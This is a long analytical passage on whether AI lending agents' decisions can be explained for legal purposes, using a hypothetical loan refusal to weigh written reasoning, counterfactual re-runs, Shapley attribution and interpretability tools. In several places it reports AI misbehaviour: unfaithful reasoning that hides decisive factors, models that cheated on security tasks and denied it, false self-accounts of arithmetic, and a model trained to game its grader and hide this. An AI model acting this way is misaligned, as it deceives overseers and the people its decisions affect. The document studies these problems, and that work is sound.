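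The steps are unlikely to be independent. The share of cases that are faithful throughout could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if no case had more than one unfaithful step (100 minus 14 times 5), to 95 per cent, if the unfaithful steps always fell in the same cases. It is probably above the 49 per cent that independence would give, because a model that tends not to mention web articles would leave them out at several related steps in the same case. There would be fewer bad cases, but each would contain several omissions that agree with each other, which makes them harder to notice.

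Some steps are also riskier than others. Opening an application leaves little room for a hidden motive. Perhaps five of the 14 steps involved a choice that affected the outcome: searching for the employer, opening the article, reading the section on insecure employment, repeating the calculation and refusing the loan. If the written reasoning for each of these steps had a 95 per cent chance of being faithful, all five would be faithful in 77 per cent of cases. At 80 per cent each, that would fall to 33 per cent. None of the experiments measured the steps of a lending agent, so they don't establish which figure to use.

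The calculation matters most to a bank that wants to present all of the agent's written reasoning as a true account. A one-page letter only has to include the steps that changed the result, but the bank can't tell from the text which steps did.

### What the tests say about explanation

Fazl Barez and colleagues draw the most sceptical conclusion in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). They point out that a model performs many calculations in parallel, so a text that follows a single line of argument can't be a transcript of them. They also describe models that make a mistake in their written working and then continue with the correct figure, without comment, so something other than the written steps must have produced the answer. They want researchers to check the text against what happens inside the model rather than ignore it. Reed and colleagues apply this conclusion to regulation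 in a footnote, which states that a model's explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth".

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted cue. The researchers replaced each text that the usual test had classed as unfaithful with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the text had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the cue. On this view, such a text is often incomplete rather than false.

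This distinction is useful for research on models, but it does little to help a bank. An account that leaves out the decisive reason doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied", even if everything in it is true.

Other researchers defend the written reasoning for a different purpose, detecting misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch models that intend to misbehave, and recommends using it alongside other methods. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) reports that it has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour. A company that monitors a million cases can benefit from a method that misses some of them, but the method doesn't help Ms Novak if her case is one it missed.

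The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a model sometimes needs it to reach an answer. Discussing their own results, Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful in tasks that demand step-by-step work than in screening CVs, where a plausible justification is easy to write. The algebra results of Lanham and colleagues support this. The bank could therefore give more weight to the agent's written arithmetic than to its remarks about risk. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning, as the institute's mathematics test shows, and many of the decisions that people contest depend on judgement rather than calculation.

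Tool calls are stronger evidence than written reasoning. Whatever the model wrote, the trace shows that it opened the article at step 7 and repeated its calculation at step 13. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Those denials were answers to questions, not reasoning written during the work, but they show why an investigator should compare what a model writes with what it did.

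Even so, the trace records the agent's calls, not the reasons for them. It can contradict the written reasoning, for instance if the model writes that it found the job cuts on the employer's website but the trace contains no call to that site. Whether the agent refused the loan because of the late payment can't be confirmed from the trace.

### Officials rationalise too

Human decision-makers don't know their own reasons very well either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Similarly, a loan officer who is put off by an applicant's accent may sincerely give affordability as the reason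 for a decision. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than people can provide.

The law requires officials to give reasons that can justify a decision, but it has never required them to report what went on in their brains. Courts generally take an official's word that she acted on the reasons she gives. One could conclude that they should accept a model's written reasoning on the same terms, unless something contradicts it.

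A model's written reasoning differs from an official's reasons because it commits nobody to its grounds until the bank adopts it. An official who signs a refusal takes responsibility for its grounds. A lawyer can question her about them, her employer can discipline her, and the next applicant can demand the same treatment. The model's text is therefore more like a draft of the bank's reasons than like testimony, and the bank should check whether it is true before adopting it.

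Scale also matters, because one model could apply the same hidden preference to a million applicants, while a prejudiced loan officer may handle a few hundred files a year and her colleagues may have different prejudices.

A model is also much easier to test than a person. Economists have long sent employers invented CVs that differ only in the name, but this tells them about employers as a group, because a single recruiter would remember seeing the same CV twice. A bank can give its agent the same application, with only one detail changed, as often as it likes. It seems fair to expect more of a decision-maker whose reasons are easier to check. Perhaps the stockings experiment also suggests that courts trust officials' accounts too readily, but that would be a reason to test people more rather than to test models less.

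### Which legal tests the text can meet

An agent's written reasoning is most useful as evidence against the organisation that relies on it. If a bank's model writes that an applicant's name sounds foreign, the bank has a serious problem, whether or not the remark decided the case. The absence of such a remark is almost no evidence that the applicant's origin played no part in the decision.

| Legal test | What the written reasoning can contribute | What it can't establish |
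|---|---|---|
| The procedure "actually applied" (GDPR) | Grounds for the bank to check, and conclusions the model drew about the person | That those grounds decided the case, or that no others did |
| Specific principal reasons (Regulation B) | Evidence that the model took up a particular factor | Which factors were the principal ones |
| Reasons from the time of the decision (public law) | A text of the right date, which an authority can adopt and send with its decision | The authority's own reasons, if no official adopted it |
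| A rational connection between facts and result (public law) | An argument that a court can examine for errors | That the argument led to the result |
| No discrimination | Evidence of a breach, if the text refers to a forbidden ground | Compliance, if it does not |
| The system's role in the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A readable account of what the agent was doing, for comparison with the trace | What the agent did, where the trace differs |

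An agent's written reasoning is most likely to be useful as evidence in public law, because two of the tests there concern when an authority gave its reasons and whether those reasons justify the result. The GDPR and the American credit rules concern what actually determined the decision, and the written reasoning can only suggest possible factors.

In Ms Novak's case, the employee has three explanations. None of them accounts for the agent doing its calculation twice, which is a clue. She can't settle the matter by reading, but she now knows to remove the article and the late payment separately and see which one changes the result.

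## Testing reasons by re-running the decision

The employee handling Ms Novak's complaint can give the agent the same case without the news article and see whether it still refuses the loan. Because an agent can decide the same case differently each time, the employee has to run the case many times with the article and many times without it, then compare the refusal rates.

If the rates differ, the bank has a counterfactual it can support with evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the software. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the values of the variables that led to the decision, and other values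 that would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. In paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court accepted a similar kind of explanation.

### Seven changes to Ms Novak's file

The bank changes each of the seven inputs to the loan decision in turn and also runs the unchanged file as a baseline. Running each of the eight versions 20 times takes 160 runs, which cost 48 euros at an assumed price of 0.30 euros a run. The case and its results are invented.

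| Input | Change | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | The file as it was | 18 |
| Application | 10,000 euros instead of 12,000 | 17 |
| Credit file | Late card payment removed | 17 |
| Bank statements | Net salary of 2,650 euros instead of 2,400 | 2 |
| News article | Removed from the search results | 1 |
| Fraud score | 10 out of 100 instead of 41 | 18 |
| Lending policy | Optional deduction deleted | 1 |
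| Living costs | 800 euros instead of 900 | 19 |

The model's written reasoning cited the late payment and the fraud score, but changing them made almost no difference. Raising the salary, removing the article and removing the deduction each turned most refusals into approvals. Of these three inputs, only the article was wrong, so it belongs at the top of the letter. The bank could write: "We ran your application again without the news article about job cuts. The system refused the loan in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 when it had the article. If you do not work for that company, please tell us."

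The bank needs this evidence before it can write that it "would have approved the loan". An American lender could use the same result to identify the principal reason to give in its notice. A public authority can't use a new test to supply reasons it didn't have when it made the decision, but it can check the ones it saved. Mr Horvat's city, for example, could re-run the decision without the electricity readings and see whether its agent still concluded that he lived with Ms Lang.

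The test measures what the agent usually does with a file, which may differ from what it did when it made the original decision. If the unchanged file had led to a refusal in only 10 of 20 runs, Ms Novak's original refusal would have been partly due to chance, and no fact about her would fully explain it. She would also have a new complaint, that the bank's system approves the same application about half the time.

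### How much 20 runs can show

The standard error of a refusal rate *p* measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate near one half and 20 runs, that is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. A measured rate of 50 per cent is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 72 per cent.

The error is smaller near 0 or 100 per cent, but the usual way of calculating a range from it is less reliable there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for re-running agents that uses Wilson intervals, a standard correction for this problem. With this method, the true refusal rate is probably between 70 and 97 per cent with the article and between 1 and 24 per cent without it. These ranges are far apart, so 20 runs are enough to establish that the article mattered.

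Twenty runs of each version are too few to show that the late payment had no effect. The agent refused 17 times without it and 18 times with it, a difference that could be chance or a real effect of 5 percentage points. To tell which, the bank would need about 350 runs of each version, at a cost of 210 euros. The bank can truthfully write that the late payment did not decide the case, but not that it had no influence.

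Spending 48 euros is reasonable when a customer disputes a loan of 12,000 euros. A bank that refuses 50,000 people a year would pay 2.4 million euros to test every refusal this way. If it already suspects one input, it can run only the baseline and a version with that input changed, for 12 euros a case.

### Dividing a refusal among several inputs

In the table, removing the article lowers the refusal rate by 85 points, deleting the deduction lowers it by 85 and raising the salary lowers it by 80. These drops add up to 250 points, although the rate started at only 90 per cent. Each input looks fully responsible because the refusal depended on all three.

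Changing one input at a time can also miss a real cause. If the agent had found two articles about the job cuts, either might have been enough for the deduction. Removing one would leave the other, so neither would appear to have caused it. The bank could look for such cases by changing the inputs two at a time. Seven inputs make 21 pairs, and testing them would cost another 126 euros.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, deals with both problems. The value for input *i* is

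*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, seven in this case. The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the refusal rate when the bank keeps Ms Novak's real inputs in *S* and replaces all the others.

The bank starts with a file in which it has replaced every input. It restores her real inputs one at a time, in random order, and notes how much the refusal rate rises when it restores input *i*. The Shapley value of input *i* is the average rise over all possible orders. Seven inputs can be real or replaced in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so an exact calculation with 20 runs per combination takes 2,560 runs and costs 768 euros.

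Suppose the refusal rate is 90 per cent when the article, the deduction and Ms Novak's salary are all real, and 5 per cent otherwise. The rate then rises by 85 points when the last of these three is restored. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets about 28 points and the other four inputs get nothing. The shares now add up correctly, but Ms Novak would learn less from them than from the test that needs fewer runs, because her true salary and the mistaken article get the same score. Equal shares would be more useful to Mr Reyes, whom the agent refused over three minor faults that counted only together.

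Shah tested the method on a simulated process in which two of three steps had to go wrong together to cause a failure. The method assigned those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing, for a total of 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works on a small problem with a known answer, but it has not been shown to work on a lending agent. Shah also reduces the amount of computation by sampling some of the orders instead of trying every combination, which makes the result less precise.

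The choice of *v* matters as much as the formula. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools by measuring how similar the agent's reply with only some of the tools is to its reply with all of them. Similarity would be a poor choice of *v* for loans, because a refusal and an approval can share most of their wording, so the bank should count approvals and refusals instead.

The explanation method SHAP can also mislead if someone applies it to a stand-in for the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model as a stand-in to predict an airline service agent's success from six yes-or-no judgments about each run. They then used SHAP to rank the judgments by their influence on that model, and following the user's intent ranked first. The ranking explains the simple model's predictions, not the agent's behavior in any particular run.

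### Letting the path vary or holding it fixed

Wachter and colleagues assume that everything else stays the same when one variable changes. That is easy to arrange for a formula with twelve inputs. But when the bank removes the article, the agent may no longer read the section on insecure employment or repeat its calculation, and the bank has to decide whether to allow these further changes.

A re-run can let the agent choose its own steps after the change, as the 160 runs did. It can also hold the path fixed by replaying steps 1 to 13 as recorded, with the text of the article blanked out, and asking the model only for the final decision. Invented results again show the difference.

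| | Path varies | Path fixed |
|---|---|---|
| With the article | 18 of 20 refused | 20 of 20 refused |
| Without the article | 1 of 20 refused | 19 of 20 refused |
| Effect of the article | 85 points | 5 points |

With the path fixed, the model's input still includes a calculation that ends 37 euros short, so it refuses the loan. An employee who ran only this version would conclude that the article was harmless. The result is correct, but it shows only whether the article had any further influence after the agent made the deduction. Ms Novak wants to know whether she would have got the loan without the article, and to find that out, the employee has to let the path vary.

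The same choice can hide discrimination. Suppose an agent searches for bad news more often when an applicant has a foreign-sounding name. If the bank changes the name but replays the same searches, the agent will appear to treat both names equally. Holding the path fixed still helps locate where an influence entered the decision. In this case, it shows that the article affected the refusal almost entirely through the deduction.

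Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, measured how often a document matters because it leads a search agent to other information. Their agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. A reader given only that passage can't answer the question, but without it the agent would not have known whose party to look up.

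For 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and let the agent continue without it. They compared how much worse the agent did with how useful the document was to a model that read only that document. Across 23,322 observations, the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. About 36 per cent of the documents were no help when read alone, but the agent did worse without them. "Worse" could mean a weaker next search or an extra step as well as a wrong answer, and the agent used a small model, so 36 per cent isn't the share of documents that decide a case. The finding is still evidence against judging an article's importance by reading it. The news article contained nothing about Ms Novak's finances, but it affected the decision by leading the agent to open a section of the policy.

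If the agent takes a different path, it may request pages the bank never saved. The bank also has to disconnect any tool that acts on the outside world, or the re-runs might send Ms Novak 160 letters. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason.

### Changes that can't happen alone

Some of the changes made in the test are easy to make in a file but harder to make in a person's life. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that she needs a higher income may take a better-paid job. But the new job resets her length of employment, so the lender may refuse her again.

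The same could happen to Ms Novak. If the bank told her she needed 2,608 euros a month, she might change employers to earn it and start on probation. The agent would then have a real reason to consider her job insecure. A bank can reduce this risk by testing realistic combinations of changes, such as a higher salary together with a new contract, as Wachter and colleagues recommend.

An agent may react to the edit itself. If the bank raises the salary in the statements but not on the application form, the agent may refuse because the mismatch looks like fraud, a reason that the test created. Similarly, a blank page in place of the article might prompt another search, so the bank should remove the result from the list or replace it with an ordinary article about the right company. It should report which it did, because the refusal rate may depend on it.

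Barocas and colleagues also object to the idea of a smallest change. Ms Novak could have passed the second calculation with a salary 9 per cent higher or a loan about 65 per cent smaller. The salary change is smaller, but she can ask for a smaller loan today and may wait years for a rise. Lenders usually compare such changes by how widely each figure varies in their data, not by how hard the change would be for her. This objection is a good reason to offer several counterfactuals. It matters less when she wants to contest the refusal, because removing a false article requires nothing of her.

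They also object that an applicant may do what the letter suggests and find that the lender has changed its model, or that she now qualifies only at a high interest rate. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan. Lenders would resist an unlimited promise, especially if they replace their agent's model every few months, but they could put an expiry date and an interest rate in the letter.

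### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its decision would take much less work than re-running the decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on seven models with simple predictions, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than 50,000 dollars. They first recorded each model's answer for every possible combination of facts. They then asked the model to change a case so that its answer would be different, and checked the changed case against the recorded answers.

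The models usually suggested a change that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the data in 46 per cent of cases when asked what would make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from an average of 97 per cent to 36 per cent. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32 per cent of cases on any task.

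When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91 per cent of its failed suggestions failed every time, so unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures. A bank that relied on such answers might tell Ms Novak that she needed 5,000 euros a month, which is true but useless, or 2,450, which is false. The study tested 2025 models on very simple tasks, and the researchers expect worse results on harder ones.

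A newer study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to models' explanations of their own decisions. In it, 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each decided a case and explained the decision. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation removed 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

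In one of these failures, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its stated reason was that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounded reasonable, and only the second run showed that it hadn't determined the answer. The bank can therefore use the model's explanation to decide which inputs to test first, but it shouldn't send the explanation to Ms Novak untested.

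### Finding the decisive step

The employee may also want to know where in the 14 steps the case went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. The best automated method, in which a language model reads the log, identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent.

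Later methods score higher. *FALAT* (2026) reaches 46.0 per cent on runs by automatically designed groups of agents and 29.1 per cent on runs by a hand-built group. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to the full trace, including each agent's input, raised accuracy from 17 to 30 per cent. Re-running the system to check the suspected steps raised it only to 33 per cent, or about seven more correct answers in 220 cases.

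Some high scores reflect little understanding of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without using the run's content, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data. In most of the failures the agent had given up, and by convention the label for those is near the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, and for these the rule did little better than chance.

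Another problem is that models trained on artificial errors can learn a shortcut instead of learning to find the cause of a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro consists of 12,326 failed runs, which its developers made by inserting errors into successful runs, so the cause of each failure is known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on the benchmark's labels had learned to look for the place where one type of agent's reasoning stopped. These models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but adding ordinary reasoning after that place lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

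*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that failures often have several plausible causes, so there may not be a single right answer. For Ms Novak's refusal, Zhang and colleagues' rule would probably select step 7, where the agent accepted an article about the wrong company. Shah instead looks for the last step at which letting the agent choose again still prevents the failure in some runs. That might be step 12, after which the agent applied the optional deduction.

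Shah's rule also depends on the agent being somewhat unpredictable. If the agent made the deduction every time it read the article, letting it choose again at any later step would not change the decision, even though the article was decisive. For a letter to an applicant, changing what the agent read is therefore a better test than letting it repeat a choice. Knowing the step is more useful to a bank that wants to repair its agent, because the bank could add a check on the employer's name at step 7 or require a clerk's approval at step 12.

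### Disagreeing methods and interested parties

Methods that explain a decision after it has been made often contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. One had seen one method show a bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal and another show it counting in favour of approval. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

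*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by training models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Re-running an agent has an advantage because it records what the agent does instead of approximating it with a simpler formula. Re-runs can still disagree, as the effects of 85 and 5 points for the same article show, but the bank can say exactly why those two numbers differ and which one answers the applicant's question.

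Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, are more concerned about who chooses the explanation. A developer looking for a fault wants the most informative one, but a bank facing a complaint wants one the customer can't contest, and it usually has many to choose from. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every individual. They conclude that such explanations can't serve the purposes of transparency law when the two sides' interests conflict.

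Ms Novak's bank could do this without saying anything false, by reporting only the result for the higher salary. Every re-run would confirm that result, so testing can expose a false explanation but not a selective one.

The bank would have much less freedom if it had to decide, before seeing the results, which inputs to change, what to replace them with, how many runs to make and whether the path may vary. It would then report every change that reversed the decision, which in this case means three items that fit easily in a letter. A data protection authority could also repeat the test with its own changes, provided the bank has kept the file and the model is still available.

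Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the system doesn't need the bank's explanation and would do better to test the decisions directly. They are right about an authority that wants to know whether an agent discriminates, since it can change the names on a thousand applications and count the refusals. But Ms Novak has no access to the agent, so she still depends on the bank's explanation.

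## Looking inside the model for the reasons

Re-running Ms Novak's case shows which inputs changed the decision, but not what the model did with them. Interpretability research tries to find that out by studying the calculations inside the model. This work matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. Each layer of a language model changes the vectors that represent the tokens, which researchers call activations. Activations hold what the model has worked out so far, including things it never writes, but nobody can read them directly.

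### Probes, features, circuits and interventions

A probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers might collect activations from applications by German and foreign applicants and train a small formula to tell the two groups apart:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability *p* that the applicant is foreign. If the probe is usually right about new applications, the activations contain the applicant's nationality, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. An agent that has read the application form will almost always represent the applicant's nationality, just as a clerk who has read the form knows it.

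Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them do several unrelated jobs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. A feature often corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. There may be millions of features, but almost all have a strength of zero for any given token, so a researcher can examine the few that are active. She names a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

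Circuit tracing links features into a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next word of the output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates each part's contribution by multiplying its activity by the effect of a small change in that activity on the output's score. If the activity is 3 and one more unit would raise the score by 0.2, the contribution is 0.6.

In an intervention, researchers switch a feature off, or replace it with another, and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the feature helped to cause the original answer.

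### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed them with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had used the intermediate step that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

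"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers used a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced a graph of how these features affected one another for this sentence, then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activated features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together led to "Austin".

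The graph described the replacement model, so the researchers then intervened in the original model to check it. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

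This is good evidence of a reasoning step that the model never wrote down. But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut at the same time. Working out the state first is only part of the explanation, even for a sentence this short.

The same research exposed some false explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. On a harder problem, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected words of a model's reasoning to find such cases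 automatically.

### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to analyze a prompt of only tens of words. A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, but checking it takes longer.

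Every graph leaves two things unexplained. The first is the difference between the original model and its replacement, which the graph represents as error nodes that nobody can interpret. The second is how the model forms its attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Attention moves information from one part of the text to another, so a graph might show that the news article influenced the agent without explaining why the model drew on the article rather than the employer's website.

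### Putting internal states into words

Several newer methods produce sentences instead of graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation *h* in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and the rebuilt version *ĥ*, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which requires the description to carry information about the activation but doesn't require it to be true.

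The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model had classified the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A lending agent could likewise classify an applicant without saying so.

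In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions, and a circuit graph made as a check, indicated that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied more on its own figure. A trace therefore proves that a tool returned a result, but not that the model used it. Ms Novak's file would look the same whether her agent used its calculator's result or ignored it.

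According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 version's claims about the theme of a text were right, but only 28 per cent of those about names and other entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Researchers can check these claims against the text the model was reading, but they can't check claims about the model's thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

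*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions, by training one version on sensible descriptions and another on deliberately false ones, using a small model and little data. The first version recovered 70 per cent of the variation in the activations and the second recovered 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the second version's claims were implausible. Even in the first version, only 7.6 per cent of claims were plausible by the end of training.

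A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. This is convenient for an investigator, but the question may suggest an answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested three question-answering methods on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The methods invented a patient's name in 87 to 99 per cent of cases. The researchers' own method, which reconstructs the text and then has a separate model answer from it, invented a name in 10 per cent. It gave the right name in only 3 per cent, so it improved mainly by leaving the name out. On ordinary texts of up to 64 tokens, the best version of each trained method scored between 0.42 and 0.64 out of 1 for recovering the content.

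An investigator can't rely on an oracle to report every relevant concept, or on its stated confidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles can fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its answer is right. In one informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), asking the original model follow-up questions exposed its factual errors about as well as using an oracle did.

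*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more modest tool, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later, on average across many contexts. The lens has shown that a model recognised suspicious search results as an attack before it wrote anything about them. Its developers call it approximate and incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that can be expressed in a single token.

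### The size of the loan case

Ms Novak's case is about 60,000 tokens long. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the whole case at just one layer of the model would produce 30 million tokens of text, much of it false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

A circuit graph explains only one output token. If the agent wrote 5,000 tokens, a complete account would need 5,000 graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a powerful chip. At that rate, producing the graphs would take 69 days, and a researcher who spent an hour reading each one would need about three working years. The fraud-scoring agent may run on a different model, which would need its own analysis.

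The bank could start with the word that committed the agent to refusing the loan, rather than trace every token. But the graph would probably lead back only to the calculation that ended 37 euros short, as with a re-run that holds the path fixed. To reach the article, the bank would also have to trace the agent's earlier choices.

If the graph for each of the agent's five important choices had an independent one-in-four chance of giving insight, all five would do so in about 0.1 per cent of cases. This is only a rough guide, because the one-in-four figure comes from a 2025 method applied to much shorter prompts. Syed and colleagues also regard a full mechanistic understanding of long agent runs as far beyond current capabilities, but they think studying particular mechanisms is feasible.

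### Testing one suspicion

Suppose Ms Novak suspects that the agent refused her because she is a foreigner. The bank could change the nationality on her form and re-run the decision, but the agent might still infer her real nationality from her name, her place of birth or the language of her payment references. If the bank runs an open-weight model, it can try to remove that inference inside the model.

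Engineers would train a probe for nationality and test it on applications it hadn't seen. They would then shift the model's activations to the midpoint between German and foreign applicants, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender in their hiring study, and rerun the agent on the case from the start. As a control, they would repeat this with a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any disturbance might change the result.

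Say the agent refuses the loan in 90 of 100 normal runs, in 88 with nationality neutralised and in 89 with the random shift. Nationality then had no large effect, though a small one is still possible because the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 4. If neutralising nationality had cut the refusals to 40 while the random shift left them at 89, the bank would have strong evidence of discrimination, even if the written reasoning never mentioned her nationality.

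A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because the model may represent nationality in several ways, and the engineers may have neutralised only some of them. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that a safety audit that finds no problem using their methods should reassure people only slightly. The bank can strengthen a negative result by showing that the same intervention works on a model it has deliberately trained to discriminate.

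To run this test, someone must first suspect the right reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see their method mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for other methods to check. A few descriptions from the steps where the agent made a choice might mention insecure work or a foreign applicant, and an engineer could then test each idea separately. This could be worthwhile even if many of the descriptions are false, as long as nobody gives Ms Novak an untested one.

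### Why the tools may improve

Lindsey and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how useful such methods can be, and some of the work involved has already become easier. ADAG groups and names features automatically. It reproduced the main steps of the Dallas example on an open model, and its labels predicted what the groups responded to about as well as human labels did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers found that circuits can be just as sparse when traced through a model's own neurons, which could remove the need to train a separate set of features.

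AI agents using a natural language autoencoder have also found the underlying cause of a model's behavior without seeing its training data. For this test, researchers had trained the model to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The main training stage for an autoencoder on a mid-sized open model took a day and a half on 16 chips. At an assumed three euros per chip-hour, that is about 1,700 euros, which a bank could spread over every case it investigates with that model.

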